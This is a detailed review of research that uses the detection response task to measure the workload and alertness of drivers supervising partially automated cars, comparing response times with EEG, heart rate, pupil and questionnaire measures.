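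Drivers' own workload ratings can also change with the length of the drive, but not necessarily in the same way as their response times. Vasta and Biondi describe a simulator study by Saxby and colleagues that gave separate groups drives of 10, 30 and 50 minutes. After the two shorter drives, people rated the workload of manual and automated driving similarly. After 50 minutes, those who had driven manually rated their workload higher than those who had used automation. On a long drive, people can therefore rate automated driving as less demanding than manual driving while their responses to the DRT become slower.

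Fatigue can also carry over from one drive to the next. Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher (2017), in *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, found that people rated themselves sleepier as a series of short simulator drives went on, so the order of conditions matters even in short drives.

### Six to eight weeks with a partly automated car

Most road studies have tested people who had never used partial automation. They may concentrate harder than they would after a month of use, because the system is new to them. Amy McDonnell and colleagues therefore tested 30 newcomers, lent each of them a partly automated car for their commute, and tested them again six to eight weeks later. *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment.

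The participants commuted for at least 40 minutes a day. In both test sessions they drove on Interstate 15, which is straight and busy, and Interstate 80, which is quieter and winds through mountains. They drove each road once manually and once with automation while responding to vibrations on the right forearm.

| Road and mode | First session (ms) | After 6–8 weeks (ms) | Change (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
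| I-15, manual | 431 | 419 | −12 |
| I-15, automated | 476 | 439 | −37 |
| I-80, manual | 435 | 434 | −1 |
| I-80, automated | 483 | 479 | −4 |

In the first session, automation slowed responses by 45 milliseconds on I-15, which is straight, and 48 milliseconds on I-80, which is winding. In the second session, after weeks of practice, the delay was 20 milliseconds on I-15 and 45 milliseconds on I-80. Practice seems to have reduced the delay mainly on the straight road.

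Practice alone probably doesn't explain the faster responses, because getting better at the DRT should have sped them up about equally in manual and automated drives. On I-15, responses sped up by 25 milliseconds more with automation than without it. The experiment had no comparison group that returned after the same interval without using an automated car, but it is hard to see why time alone would have affected mainly the automated drives on one road.

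Strayer and colleagues interpret the change as a sign that drivers gave less attention to the driving task under automation on the simpler road. The drivers may equally have become more skilled at supervising and could watch the car just as well with less effort. Response times alone can't distinguish these explanations. Even after the practice period, responses on I-15 were slower with automation than in manual driving.

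The difference between the roads may also depend on where people practised. They mainly used the cars to commute on motorways, so they may have gained more experience of straight, busy stretches than of mountain bends. Drivers may also have to intervene more often on a winding road, or at least be ready to, even if they know the system well.

The change is less certain than the p-values make it look. The reported value was below .001 for the drop in the automation delay between sessions and .02 for the difference between the roads. These tests used tens of thousands of responses from only 30 people and, like the analyses of the 71 drivers, assumed that the effect was the same for everyone.

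If the 25-millisecond improvement on I-15 varied between people with a standard deviation of 70 milliseconds, a 95 per cent interval for the average improvement, based on 30 people, would run from about −1 to 51 milliseconds. That range includes zero, meaning no improvement. The evidence for an improvement would be stronger if people varied less.

Response times vary considerably between visits. Lohani and colleagues (2024) tested how consistent each person's response times were over four visits, each with a different car. With automation on, about 69 per cent of the variation came from lasting differences between people. The rest came from whatever changed between visits, including the car. A drop of 37 milliseconds for one driver would therefore be weak evidence of a practice effect, which only an average over many drivers can reveal.

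Results also differ between studies by as much as the apparent effect of practice. Newcomers in Lohani and colleagues' study were only about 14 milliseconds slower with automation, while newcomers in McDonnell and colleagues' study, who drove the same two motorways, were 45 to 48 milliseconds slower at their first session. This unexplained difference makes any exact estimate of the practice effect hard to trust.

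Drivers missed slightly more vibrations with automation on, but their hit rate did not change significantly between sessions. Neither EEG alpha power nor frontal theta power differed between modes or sessions. Frontal theta power is the strength of slower rhythms, at 4 to 8 cycles per second, at the front of the head, and it usually rises with mental effort.

The EEG results are weak evidence against an effect of practice, because the measures detected mainly large differences. Alpha power was about four times as high when people rested with their eyes closed as when they drove, but it did not differ significantly between driving and doing the DRT in a parked car. It could therefore easily miss a small change in how closely people supervise the automation. Theta power did differ between driving and the parked DRT, so its lack of change with practice is somewhat more informative.

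The faster responses in this experiment came at the second session, weeks after the first. Vasta and Biondi discuss the experiment alongside the studies of long drives and mistakenly describe the faster responses as coming later in the automated drive. The experiment does not conflict with the finding that responses slow during a drive, because a driver could respond faster after two months of practice than on the first day and still respond more slowly as each journey goes on.

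In Stapel and colleagues' small study, automation also delayed owners' responses less than newcomers', but the owners had chosen to buy the car and may have differed from the newcomers in other ways. Lending cars to newcomers avoids this problem. Neither study tested whether experienced drivers' responses slow more or less than newcomers' during an hour of supervising.

### When drivers choose the mode

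In almost all these experiments, the researchers decided when the automation was on, whereas on an ordinary journey the driver decides. Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, filmed the same 30 people during the six to eight weeks between their test sessions. The drivers could use automation whenever they thought it safe, except on one day a week, when the researchers asked them not to use it. Those days provided manual drives by the same people on the same commutes for comparison.

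When free to choose, the drivers used automation more than 70 per cent of the time on the interstate. They used it less when driving was more demanding. Cooper and colleagues found no significant rise in fidgeting or signs of fatigue when drivers used automation, compared with the control days.

Vasta and Biondi describe this study inconsistently. In their table, they report no difference in workload between automated driving and driving on the manual days, but higher workload with automation than when drivers could choose. In their discussion, they say that automation reduced workload when the researchers set the mode. The original study supports neither claim about workload. The researchers coded visible behaviour from video and did not use response times, and their main finding was that fatigue and fidgeting did not rise significantly.

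Drivers' choices about when to use automation can distort a simple comparison of response times with and without it. Suppose drivers with several weeks of practice spend half their time on straight roads like I-15 and half on winding roads like I-80. They use automation for 95 per cent of their driving on the straight roads and 45 per cent on the winding ones, or 70 per cent overall. Using the second-session averages from the table above, their mean response time would be 452 milliseconds with automation and 433 without it. This difference of 19 milliseconds understates how much automation slows their responses, which is an average of 33 milliseconds when they drive both roads equally in each mode.

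The comparison understates the delay because most of the automated driving takes place on the easier road. A study of everyday driving would therefore need to compare the two modes on similar roads, as Cooper and colleagues tried to do with their manual days. An experiment that gives both roads equal weight measures the effect of automation on a given road more fairly, but it includes more automated driving in difficult conditions than drivers would choose.

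Drivers in the commuting study received more frequent warnings from the car as they gained experience. These warnings often appear when the driver has looked away from the road or put too little pressure on the steering wheel. Strayer and colleagues take the increase as a sign of more relaxed monitoring. In surveys during the same weeks, drivers also reported becoming more comfortable letting their minds wander.

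These findings make it less likely that the faster responses on I-15 came only from greater skill. Drivers may also have learned that they could safely wait for a warning before adjusting their grip. They did more non-driving tasks as the weeks went on, but the increase did not depend on whether the automation was available. It may have come from growing familiarity with the car or the study.

Being able to choose when to use automation could either limit or increase how much drivers' responses slow during a long drive. Drivers who notice they are getting drowsy can switch the automation off and steer, which participants in an hour-long experiment usually can't do. But drivers also prefer to use automation when driving is easy, which is when they have the least to keep them alert.

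## Does a slow response mean too much workload or too little?

A slow response can mean too much workload or too little, and the response time alone cannot show which. Drivers respond slowly when supervising the automation takes up their attention, but also when they are drowsy, bored or thinking about something else. Biondi calls this the "interpretation conundrum".

Biondi starts from the inverted U, a curve on which performance peaks at moderate workload and falls on either side. Drivers can therefore respond late either because they have too much to do or because they have too little. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to rely on a theory about whether automation lowers or raises workload, and slower responses fit either theory.

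Suppose, for example, that workload runs from 0 to 10 and that responses are fastest, at 440 milliseconds, when workload is 5. Moving away from 5 in either direction slows responses by 5 milliseconds times the square of the distance.

| Workload | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response time (ms) | 565 | 520 | 485 | 460 | 445 | 440 | 445 | 460 | 485 | 520 | 565 |

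If a driver's average response time is 440 milliseconds in manual driving and 485 milliseconds with the automation on, workload has either fallen from 5 to 2 or risen from 5 to 8.

Similar response times are ambiguous too. A driver whose workload fell from 7 in manual driving to 3 with automation would average 460 milliseconds in both. The similar averages that Lohani and colleagues found in their 71 drivers therefore do not show by themselves that workload stayed the same.

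### Opposite readings of the same slowing

The two early road studies of the Tesla Model S are the clearest example of opposite explanations for slower responses under Autopilot. The Utah researchers, who also found lower heart rates, attributed the slowing to a fall in arousal. Stapel and colleagues attributed it to the work of monitoring, and in their study the slowing seemed larger in heavy traffic, where there was more to monitor.

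In another case, researchers drew opposite conclusions from slower responses by what are almost certainly the same 71 drivers. In their report for the AAA Foundation, Strayer and colleagues took the slower responses as a sign that drivers paid slightly more attention to the road. In the 2023 paper on the same four cars, Biondi and colleagues, including Strayer, took them as a sign of lower workload and failing vigilance. Biondi's team wrote that their reading followed "our decision to ground ourselves in the literature of user automation".

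Both explanations could be partly right, because one is based on the average for whole drives and the other mainly on how responses changed during them. A driver might work hard at supervising the automation for ten minutes and then lose interest. But responses were only about 12 milliseconds slower on average, so there is little slowing for two causes to explain.

Carmakers need to know whether a slow response means too much workload or too little, because the remedies conflict. The car should show drivers less and require less of them if supervising overloads them, but give them more to do if it underloads them. A simpler display could make underload worse.

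### Weaknesses of the inverted U

Biondi uses the curve only as a visual aid and acknowledges its problems. One is that nobody has established where the peak lies for a driver supervising automation, so researchers can place any result on whichever side of the peak suits their theory, and no pattern of response times would prove the curve wrong.

The curve also conflates arousal with workload. The Yerkes-Dodson law, from which it comes, is about arousal, but driving researchers usually put workload on the horizontal axis. A driver who is fighting off sleep has low arousal but may be making a great effort, which would put them on the left of an arousal curve and the right of a workload curve. In *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, Solís-Marcos and colleagues similarly distinguish underload, in which people invest less effort or have less capacity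 available, from vigilance, which is demanding and stressful work.

The experiment behind the Yerkes-Dodson curve offers limited support for applying it to a task as easy as pressing a button in response to a buzz on the collarbone. In 1908, Robert Yerkes and John Dodson gave mice electric shocks for choosing the wrong box. Moderate shocks produced the fastest learning when the boxes were hard to tell apart, but when the choice was easy, the mice learned faster as the shocks got stronger.

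The curve is also hard to apply to a secondary task, because a driver with less to do has more spare capacity and should respond sooner. To explain a slow response by underload, researchers have to add another process, such as shrinking capacity, drowsiness or mind-wandering. Drowsiness and mind-wandering take time or a dull road to develop, although the shrinking capacity that Young and Stanton propose could occur within minutes. Higher workload is therefore the simpler explanation when alert drivers make a short drive in traffic. Underload becomes more plausible as the drive gets longer and the road emptier.

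### The psychomotor vigilance task

Sleep researchers use a very similar test, the psychomotor vigilance task (PVT), and interpret slow responses only as a sign of sleepiness. In the PVT, a person presses a button whenever a stimulus appears, which happens at random intervals of 2 to 10 seconds, usually for ten minutes. People with excessive daytime sleepiness respond more slowly and less accurately than others. Biondi also describes a study of night driving in which PVT responses slowed as drivers became drowsier in the early hours.

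Researchers can read slow responses on the psychomotor vigilance test (PVT) as drowsiness because people do the test on its own, with no other task taking up their capacity. During automated driving, people also have to supervise the car, so a slow response could come from either drowsiness or the demands of supervising.

Researchers could use this difference by giving the PVT immediately after a drive, when the work of supervising has stopped. If people were slower after an automated drive than after a manual one, they would probably have lost alertness. Workload would be the more likely cause if they had been slow only while supervising. The method could miss some drowsiness, since people may become more alert as soon as a dull drive ends.

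*Mind the road* came close to making this comparison. Twenty-eight people spent an hour driving manually and an hour supervising automation in a simulator, in varying order, and took a five-minute PVT before, between and after the drives. Their average response time rose from 307 milliseconds at the start to 323 after the first hour, and was 324 after the second. The published averages combine people who had just driven manually with people who had just supervised, so they show that people responded more slowly after an hour at the wheel, but not whether automation slowed them more than manual driving did.

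### What other measures should show

Biondi recommends combining the DRT with other measures and looking for evidence both for and against the favoured explanation. The most useful measures would change in one direction when workload rises and in the other when a driver is underloaded. The table gives the usual predictions.

| Measure | If workload has risen | If the driver is underloaded |
|---|---|---|
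| DRT response time | Longer | Longer |
| EEG alpha power | Lower | Higher |
| Heart rate | Higher | Lower |
| Heart rate variability | Lower | Higher |
| Pupil size | Larger | Smaller |
| Brain response to a tone | Smaller | Smaller if effort or capacity has fallen, otherwise larger |
| NASA-TLX rating | Higher | Lower, unless staying alert is hard work |

The alpha prediction follows *A Review of Psychophysiological Measures to Assess Cognitive States in Real-World Driving* (Lohani, Payne and Strayer, 2019). Lohani and colleagues set out the heart predictions before testing their 71 drivers. Heart rate variability is the variation in the time between heartbeats. The pupil prediction draws on work such as *On the Cost of Detection Response Task Performance on Cognitive Load* (Biondi, Balasingam and Ayare, 2021), which used pupil diameter as a sign of load during the n-back task.

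Brain responses to tones and workload ratings do not separate the two states cleanly, for reasons that the studies below illustrate.

### Alpha power in simulators and on the road

In simulators, alpha power has tended to be higher during automated driving, as expected if drivers are underloaded. In *Mind the road*, it was higher throughout the hour, by an average of 1.9 decibels (about 55 per cent more power) when measured with a standard EEG cap. Drivers also closed their eyes more while supervising the automation. Despite these differences, they detected badly parked cars about equally fast in both modes on average.

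The simulator task probably exaggerated the contrast between automated and manual driving. Participants drove at night on a road with no visible scenery, and in the manual drives a gust of wind pushed the car sideways every 12 to 15 seconds to keep them busy. Ordinary motorway driving rarely requires so much correction. Power in the slower theta rhythm also rose with automation, which could mean either more mental effort or more fatigue.

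In *Electrophysiological frequency domain analysis of driver passive fatigue under automated driving conditions*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2021) found higher alpha power as well as slower responses late in an hour of automated driving. Half the participants were on a monotonous motorway and half on a varied route through towns and tunnels. The detection task differed greatly from the ISO one. Pictures appeared at the side of the road about once a minute, and participants responded by braking.

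Responses were significantly slower with automation only in the fourth and sixth ten-minute periods, when they took about 1.75 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds without it. Alpha power was higher in the same two periods, but only on the monotonous road. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the drivers had developed passive fatigue.

Alternatively, supervising drivers may have responded more slowly because they had to move their feet further to reach the brake. Response times in the two modes were almost identical in the first ten minutes, so this would explain the difference only if drivers moved their feet away from the pedals later.

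The statistics are a bigger concern. For alpha power on the monotonous road, Zhang and colleagues report the same test statistic and p-value for all six periods, but describe only two as significant. They also report identical test results for the main effects on response time and on accuracy. Some of these figures must be mistakes. Drivers' fatigue ratings also did not differ significantly between the modes, so the evidence for passive fatigue is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests.

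Results from a real car on a closed track were closer to those from simulators. *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (2023) reports brain recordings from 23 adults who drove manually and supervised a prototype at Levels 2 and 3. Mental workload was lower with automation and, as the title indicates, fatigue and underload were more pronounced at Level 3.

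The Utah researchers did not find this pattern on public roads. They found no difference in alpha or theta power between manual and partially automated driving in either their pilot study or their experiment with commuters. A motorway with other traffic may keep drivers more alert than a simulator or an empty track. The Utah drives also lasted about 20 minutes instead of an hour, and an experimenter sat in the car. These results are evidence against strong underload in short, well-supervised drives, but they don't show what happens when someone drives alone on a long journey.

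Higher alpha power does not always mean underload. *Measuring Correlates of Mental Workload During Simulated Driving Using cEEGrid Electrodes* found higher alpha power on simple stretches of road than on complex ones, and when people drove the route a second time. The paper associates these increases with fatigue and also with a withdrawal of attention, which can occur without tiredness. *Comparing the Relative Strengths of EEG and Low-Cost Physiological Devices* adds that alpha power changes when people concentrate on one place or feature and ignore others. In that study's automated drive, alpha power rose overall but dropped temporarily in the fourth period. A supervising driver watching one part of the scene closely could therefore show a change in alpha power without being bored.

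### Brain responses to tones

Researchers can also play tones and measure how strongly the brain reacts to them. They average the EEG over many tones to find the P3, a positive peak that usually comes 250 to 400 milliseconds after the tone. A larger P3 suggests that the person gave more attention to the tone.

Solís-Marcos and colleagues used this method with 20 young adults in a simulator. A tone sounded every second, and participants pressed a button for the one in five that had a higher pitch. They completed six drives of about five minutes each at different speeds, three manually and three with partial automation. The car occasionally strayed slightly in its lane, so they had a reason to watch it.

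With automation on, participants rated the driving as less demanding, and their P3 was smaller. Response times hardly changed, averaging about 365 milliseconds in manual driving and 368 with automation. Participants responded correctly at least 98.7 per cent of the time in every condition.

If automation only freed capacity, drivers would have had more attention for the tones and the P3 should have grown, as it has in experiments that made a main task such as a video game easier. The smaller P3 suggests that drivers' capacity had shrunk or that they put in less effort. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation because each drive was short and their order was mixed.

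But a small P3 is ambiguous in the same way as a slow press, because it could also occur if supervising took attention away from the tones. Solís-Marcos and colleagues favour underload partly because participants rated the automated drives as less demanding, so their conclusion depends on how well people can judge their own workload.

In *From Driver to Supervisor*, Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023) tested 30 people in a prototype automated car on a test track. Participants heard tones but did not have to respond, so no button press competed with driving. Brain responses to unexpected sounds were largest during manual driving. Drivers rated their workload about the same in manual and Level 2 driving, and lower at Level 3. The researchers concluded that drivers paid less attention to sounds around them when the car was driving, but could not tell whether drivers had withdrawn their attention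 or supervising the car had used it up.

Both experiments found weaker brain responses during automated driving, which makes a chance result less likely. At Level 2, though, only the simulator study also found lower ratings of demand. Neither experiment shows that the weaker response would have delayed a driver's reaction to something on the road.

### Heart rate and pupils

Heart rate should be easier to interpret than response time because it should rise when workload is too high and fall when it is too low. It was lower with Autopilot on in the 2018 Tesla study, but did not differ between modes in either the Utah pilot or the study of 71 drivers.

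The way Lohani and colleagues processed the data in the larger study may have hidden a difference. They treated the first two minutes of each session as a baseline and subtracted the heart rate in those minutes from the average for the following 18. They do not say whether the automation was already on during the baseline. If it was, the subtraction would have removed any effect present from the start and left only later changes.

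Earlier simulator research points more often towards a lower heart rate during automated driving, according to de Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014) in *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*. In one experiment, heart rate averaged 82.3 beats per minute in manual driving and 75.6 with automated steering and speed. But every participant drove manually first and with automation last, and heart rate usually falls as people get used to an experiment. Another experiment found averages of 74.0 and 73.2, and a study of automated trucks found a non-significant rise from 70.3 to 72.4.

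Even a real drop in heart rate of a few beats per minute would be weak evidence of mental underload. Steering takes some physical effort, so a driver's heart rate may fall simply because they have stopped steering.

Pupils respond strongly to light, so on the road a passing cloud or a tunnel can change their size more than workload does. Researchers control the light in simulators, and in Körber and colleagues' simulator experiment, pupils shrank over an automated drive, which fits falling arousal.

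### Response times against drivers' own ratings

Questionnaire results have been much more consistent than response times. De Winter and colleagues gathered 32 studies in which people rated their workload on the NASA-TLX or a similar scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average was 43.5 for manual driving and 38.6 with adaptive cruise control, which controls only speed and distance. It was 22.7 when the car also steered. All 15 studies of cars that controlled speed, distance and steering found lower ratings than in manual driving.

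In studies where people did tasks on a screen in the car, they completed about 2.6 times as many when the car controlled both steering and speed. Drivers who do not have to steer can look at the screen for longer, even if supervising properly would take as much thought as driving. Because of this simpler explanation, the result does not necessarily confirm the ratings, though it seems to match them. Performance did not differ significantly on a few tasks that did not require looking at anything.

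Experiments have produced mixed results on how automation affects drivers' reaction times to lights and symbols. In two experiments, drivers reacted faster when steering and speed were automated, for example in 1.35 seconds compared with 1.97. In a third, they reacted more slowly, in 1.73 seconds compared with 1.06, and many complained of drowsiness. De Winter and colleagues suggested that drowsiness slows reactions under automation, but their evidence comes mainly from that third experiment.

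The large drop in workload reported in the review does not readily apply to today's partly automated cars. The review counted any system that both steered and controlled speed as highly automated, including some that let drivers stop watching the road. Only three of the 37 studies in its main table used real vehicles. More recent workload ratings in Vasta and Biondi's meta-analysis still tend to be lower with automation, but the average difference is small and not statistically significant.

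Ratings also depend on the system. In *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Tesla owners said Autopilot was relaxing and reduced mental strain. They found it more demanding to use FSD Beta, a test version of a more capable system, because it needed constant supervision. More capable automation can therefore increase a driver's workload if the driver does not trust it.

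Stapel and colleagues found that Tesla owners rated their workload as low but responded slowly. This combination could indicate underload, but the researchers argued that the owners underestimated how much work monitoring took. Conversely, an underloaded driver who is struggling to stay attentive might report a high workload, since people often rate laboratory vigilance tasks as mentally demanding even though little happens.

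### Do the measures track a single quantity?

Combining measures would be straightforward if they all reflected one underlying level of workload. Lohani and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do, using heart rate, heart rate variability, alpha power, DRT response time and hit rate from 71 drivers. They analysed manual and automated driving separately.

They began with test-retest reliability, measured by the intraclass correlation. This is the share of the variation that comes from lasting differences between people, which was 69 per cent for response time with automation on. Drivers would produce this figure if, for example, their usual response times had a standard deviation of 75 milliseconds, and each driver's visits varied around that driver's own average with a standard deviation of 50:

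75² ÷ (75² + 50²) = 0.69

Hit rate was slightly less reliable at 0.62, heart rate more so at 0.80, and alpha power highest at 0.96.

Alpha power's high reliability does not make it the best measure of workload. Alpha power differs a great deal between people for reasons unrelated to driving, and its reliability is high partly because these differences persist from one visit to the next. A person's height would have a reliability of almost 1 for the same reason, but it can't be used to measure how hard they are working. A reliable measure is not mostly noise, but it may not respond when workload changes.

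They then calculated correlations, which range from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship. The table shows the correlations between response time and the other measures during automated driving.

| Compared with response time | Between drivers | Within the same driver |
|---|---|---|
| EEG alpha power | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Heart rate | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Heart rate variability | −0.21 | 0.07 |
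| Hit rate | −0.63 | −0.33 |

Drivers with higher alpha power tended to respond more slowly than other drivers, which could reflect age or other lasting differences between them. The correlation within drivers avoids that problem by comparing each person's four visits. Drivers also tended to respond more slowly on visits when their own alpha power was higher than usual.

Response time and alpha power were positively correlated. Researchers usually interpret a slow response as high workload and high alpha power as low workload, so the correlation should have been negative if both measures mainly tracked workload. The positive correlation suggests that some of the slow responses came from drivers who had disengaged.

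This evidence is modest. A correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation within drivers, and one of 0.26 for about 7 per cent of the variation between them. Measurement error can weaken a correlation, but correcting for the reliabilities above would raise 0.26 only to about 0.32. The link is not specific to automation, since the correlations in manual driving were similar, at 0.28 between drivers and 0.13 within them, although the second was not significant.

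The near-zero correlations with heart rate could mean that response time and heart rate are largely unrelated. They could also arise if some drivers responded slowly because they were working hard and others because they were bored, since raised heart rates in one group would cancel out lowered ones in the other. An average over all 71 drivers does not show which explanation is correct.

Finally, Lohani and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in a combined score came from a factor common to all five measures. This share, called omega hierarchical, averaged 0.36 with automation on and 0.34 in manual driving. Omega total, which also counts factors shared by only some of the measures, was 0.67 with automation on. These partly shared factors therefore accounted for about another third of the variation.

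Lohani and colleagues concluded that mental workload has several dimensions, as Wickens's theory of separate resources suggests, rather than one, as in Kahneman's theory of a single pool. If so, the question of whether workload rose or fell may have no single answer, because a driver's alertness could fall while the effort of monitoring rose.

Shared equipment could also explain these results. Heart rate and its variability come from the same electrodes, and response time and hit rate come from the same button, so each pair would be related even if workload had only one dimension. The study also did not deliberately make driving much easier or harder. Measures that give conflicting results for small differences between ordinary drives might still give consistent results for a large change, such as adding the n-back task. This evidence does not support combining the five measures into a single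 workload score, but it is too early to conclude that they measure different kinds of workload.

### Changing the amount of work

Another approach is to change the demand and see whether responses get faster or slower. On the invented curve above, drivers at workloads of 2 and 8 both average 485 milliseconds. Adding two points of workload shortens the first driver's average to 445 milliseconds and lengthens the second's to 565. More traffic should therefore speed up an underloaded driver's responses and slow those of a driver who is already working hard.

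Researchers have compared different roads during automated driving, although usually for reasons other than telling overload from underload. In Stapel and colleagues' study, drivers supervising Autopilot responded more slowly on the busy road than on the quiet one. This is hard to explain by underload and supports the researchers' interpretation that slower responses reflected higher workload, at least on short drives with an instructor in the car.

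Zhang and colleagues' results suggest the opposite for longer drives. Alpha power rose only on the monotonous road, as it would if more varied driving prevented underload. But overall response times did not differ between the two routes, and errors in the reported statistics make even the alpha result doubtful.

Solís-Marcos and colleagues varied speed instead of traffic. With automation on, average response times were 364 milliseconds at 70 kilometres per hour, 363 at a speed the driver chose and 377 at 120. None of these differences was significant, although drivers rated the fastest drives as more demanding than the slowest. Changing the speed on an almost empty road may not have altered the work of supervising the automation enough to affect a simple response.

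The effect of adding a task is harder to interpret than the effect of adding traffic. A quiz might wake up a bored driver but also take attention away from the buzzer, so responses could slow even though the driver had been underloaded. *Mental workload accumulation effect of mobile phone distraction in L2 autopilot mode* examines phone use during partial automation, but a phone can occupy the eyes and hands as well as the mind. In *When Context Dominates*, people who only monitored the automation reported more workload than those who also had another task. This fits the idea that some extra activity can help, but the finding relies on participants' own ratings.

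A better test would use at least three levels of demand on the same road, with several drives at each level. If responses sped up and then slowed down as demand rose, that would show that both too little and too much workload can slow them. With only two levels, researchers could miss that a driver had too little workload at one and too much at the other.

### Fitting accumulation models

Researchers can get more information from the button presses by fitting evidence-accumulation models to them. In experiments by Tillman and colleagues and by Castro and colleagues, an added task raised the threshold for pressing and, in one case, also lowered the rate of evidence accumulation. Sleep loss, by contrast, mainly lowers that rate.

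If automation raised the threshold and left the rate unchanged, drowsiness would be an unlikely cause. Drivers would more probably be waiting longer before pressing because they were prioritizing watching the road. A lower rate would be harder to interpret, since both a demanding task and sleepiness can cause it. Researchers would still need another measure, such as alpha power or eye closure, to tell which was responsible.

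Neither of those experiments compared supervising with manual driving, so the results do not show how automation affects the threshold or the rate.

The data for such a comparison already exist. The four-car study in Utah presented roughly 200,000 stimuli, and Lohani and colleagues offer the data from their 2024 analysis to other researchers on request. If the individual responses are available, researchers could fit the models separately to the early and late parts of each drive. A higher threshold early in the drive, followed by a falling rate, would suggest that drivers began by supervising carefully and then became less alert.

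## Does the task itself change the driver's state or behaviour?

The DRT affects people who are steering or doing a memory task. They steer slightly less accurately, take longer over other tasks and find the work more demanding. The DRT's effect on drivers who only supervise the car is less certain, because its buzzer could add to their work or keep them awake when they are bored.

A driver who takes 450 milliseconds to respond to a buzz every four seconds spends about 11 per cent of the time responding. The rest of the time, the driver has to remember the instruction and stay ready for the next buzz. This uses some of the spare attention that researchers are trying to measure.

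If drivers do not give the main task full priority, some of the workload appears as worse driving instead of slower responses, so response times understate the workload.

Most studies can tolerate an effect of the DRT on drivers if that effect is constant. When researchers compare driving with and without a phone call, drivers do the DRT in both conditions, so its effect cancels out. Castro and colleagues point out that researchers cannot measure the size of the effect with this design, because it has no drive without the DRT. The effect also cancels out only if it is the same in both conditions, which is doubtful when drivers steer in one and watch the car steer itself in the other.

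### Steering and other tasks

Castro and colleagues' experiment with a steering wheel and a moving ball included runs without a detection task. The table shows the average steering error of the 17 people with usable steering data.

| Detection task | Steering error | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.97 | – |
| Bright light, as in the ISO standard | 2.15 | 9% |
| Dim light | 2.22 | 13% |
| Choice between bright and dim | 2.38 | 21% |

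Responding to the bright light increased steering error, with a 95 per cent interval of about 4 to 14 per cent. Counting backwards by threes increased it by only about 3 per cent, so responding to the light disturbed steering more than continuous mental arithmetic did.

Part of the increase in error may be physical, because participants pressed switches on their thumbs while turning the wheel, whereas counting left their hands free. That part would largely disappear in a car that steers itself. But the dim light raised the error more than the bright one, even though both required the same kind of press, so the press cannot explain the whole increase.

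Castro and colleagues also provide some evidence on whether the DRT's effect on driving cancels out when conditions are compared. Counting affected steering by about the same amount with the single-response DRT as with no DRT, but the interval for the difference (−0.09 to 0.22) was wide compared with the average effect of counting (0.07). With the choice version of the DRT, counting had a significantly smaller effect on steering. A demanding detection task can therefore hide some of the effect that researchers want to measure.

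The vibration version can also interfere with the main task. Schindhelm and Schmidt (2015), in *Evaluation of the tactile detection response task (TDRT) in a laboratory test*, asked 22 drivers to follow a winding track with a steering wheel. Participants either saw their errors on a screen or heard them as tones, and each type of feedback was tested with an easy and a hard track. Adding the DRT made tracking significantly worse in every condition except the easy track with on-screen feedback. Participants also reported more effort.

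When participants also did a second task, the effect of the DRT depended on that task. With the n-back memory task, the DRT worsened tracking but did not significantly change the accuracy of the answers. With a search for the largest circle on a display, tracking hardly changed but each search took longer. Participants could search at their own pace, so they may have maintained their tracking by searching more slowly. A researcher who timed a touchscreen menu task while participants did the DRT would therefore overestimate how long the task normally takes.

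Stojmenova and Sodnik report similar effects from a simulator study in which participants tried to hold 130 kilometres per hour on a quiet motorway. Their average speed hardly changed, but it varied more when they responded to a light on the dashboard or a vibration. Their acceleration varied more whether the signal was a light, a vibration or a tone. Participants also took longer over each part of the n-back task, though their success rate did not fall significantly.

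*Intrusiveness of a visual detection task on secondary and driving task performance* found no significant effect on driving among 16 people in a simulator, but they took longer over secondary tasks and reported more time pressure, mental load and stress. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a small effect on driving. In his 2024 review, Biondi accepts that the DRT adds some workload but considers its interference with real-world tasks minimal.

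### Pupils and mental effort

Steering could worsen because the DRT and driving compete for the hands and eyes, even if the DRT adds no mental work. In 2021, Biondi and colleagues therefore used pupil size as a separate measure of mental work. They had expected the DRT to add none because it is so simple. Twenty-eight volunteers did a control task or one of three levels of the n-back, with or without the DRT.

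Participants had larger pupils and rated their workload higher with the DRT. Their pupil size increased about as much as it did from a low-demand task to the 2-back, which seems large for a task that only requires a button press. Pupils widen briefly when a person detects a signal and moves, so some of the increase may reflect the presses themselves rather than a constant extra load.

Stojmenova and Sodnik found no significant change in pupil size in their simulator and concluded that the DRT does not add to cognitive load. However, the changing brightness of a simulated road also affects pupil size, which weakens this evidence. The slower n-back performance in the same study suggests that the DRT took up some capacity. The DRT probably adds a small mental load, but its size during real driving is uncertain.

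### What the buzzer might do to a supervising driver

On an empty motorway, the DRT may be the only thing that regularly requires a supervising driver to act. It could affect the driver in at least three ways:

- **Alerting.** The vibrations might keep a drowsy driver awake, so that researchers see less underload than the same driver would experience without the DRT.
- **Occupation.** Waiting for the buzz might give an idle driver something to do and leave less room for daydreaming.
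- **Competition.** A driver who trusts the car might concentrate on pressing quickly and watch the road less closely.

Each of these effects could speed up responses more in automated drives than in manual ones, in which case the DRT would understate any slowing caused by automation. The experiments on steering and memory tasks show that the DRT can compete with other work, but they did not test how it affects supervising. They did not test alerting or occupation at all, though both are plausible conjectures.

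If the buzzer keeps drivers alert, it does so only partly. In the 2023 road study of four partly automated cars, drivers' responses slowed over the automated drives despite a vibration every few seconds. Their alertness might have fallen further without the vibrations, but researchers cannot test this with response times, which they can record only while the driver is doing the DRT.

Stapel and colleagues describe a road study by Solís-Marcos, Ahlström and Kircher in which drivers of a Volvo S90 did a visual task, more demanding than the DRT, with the automation on and off. Owners, who had used the system for 4.5 months on average, looked at the task for longer at a time than newcomers did, and the difference was greater with the automation on. A DRT that uses vibration does not require drivers to look away, so it should compete less with watching the road, but experienced users may still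 give it more attention when the car is steering.

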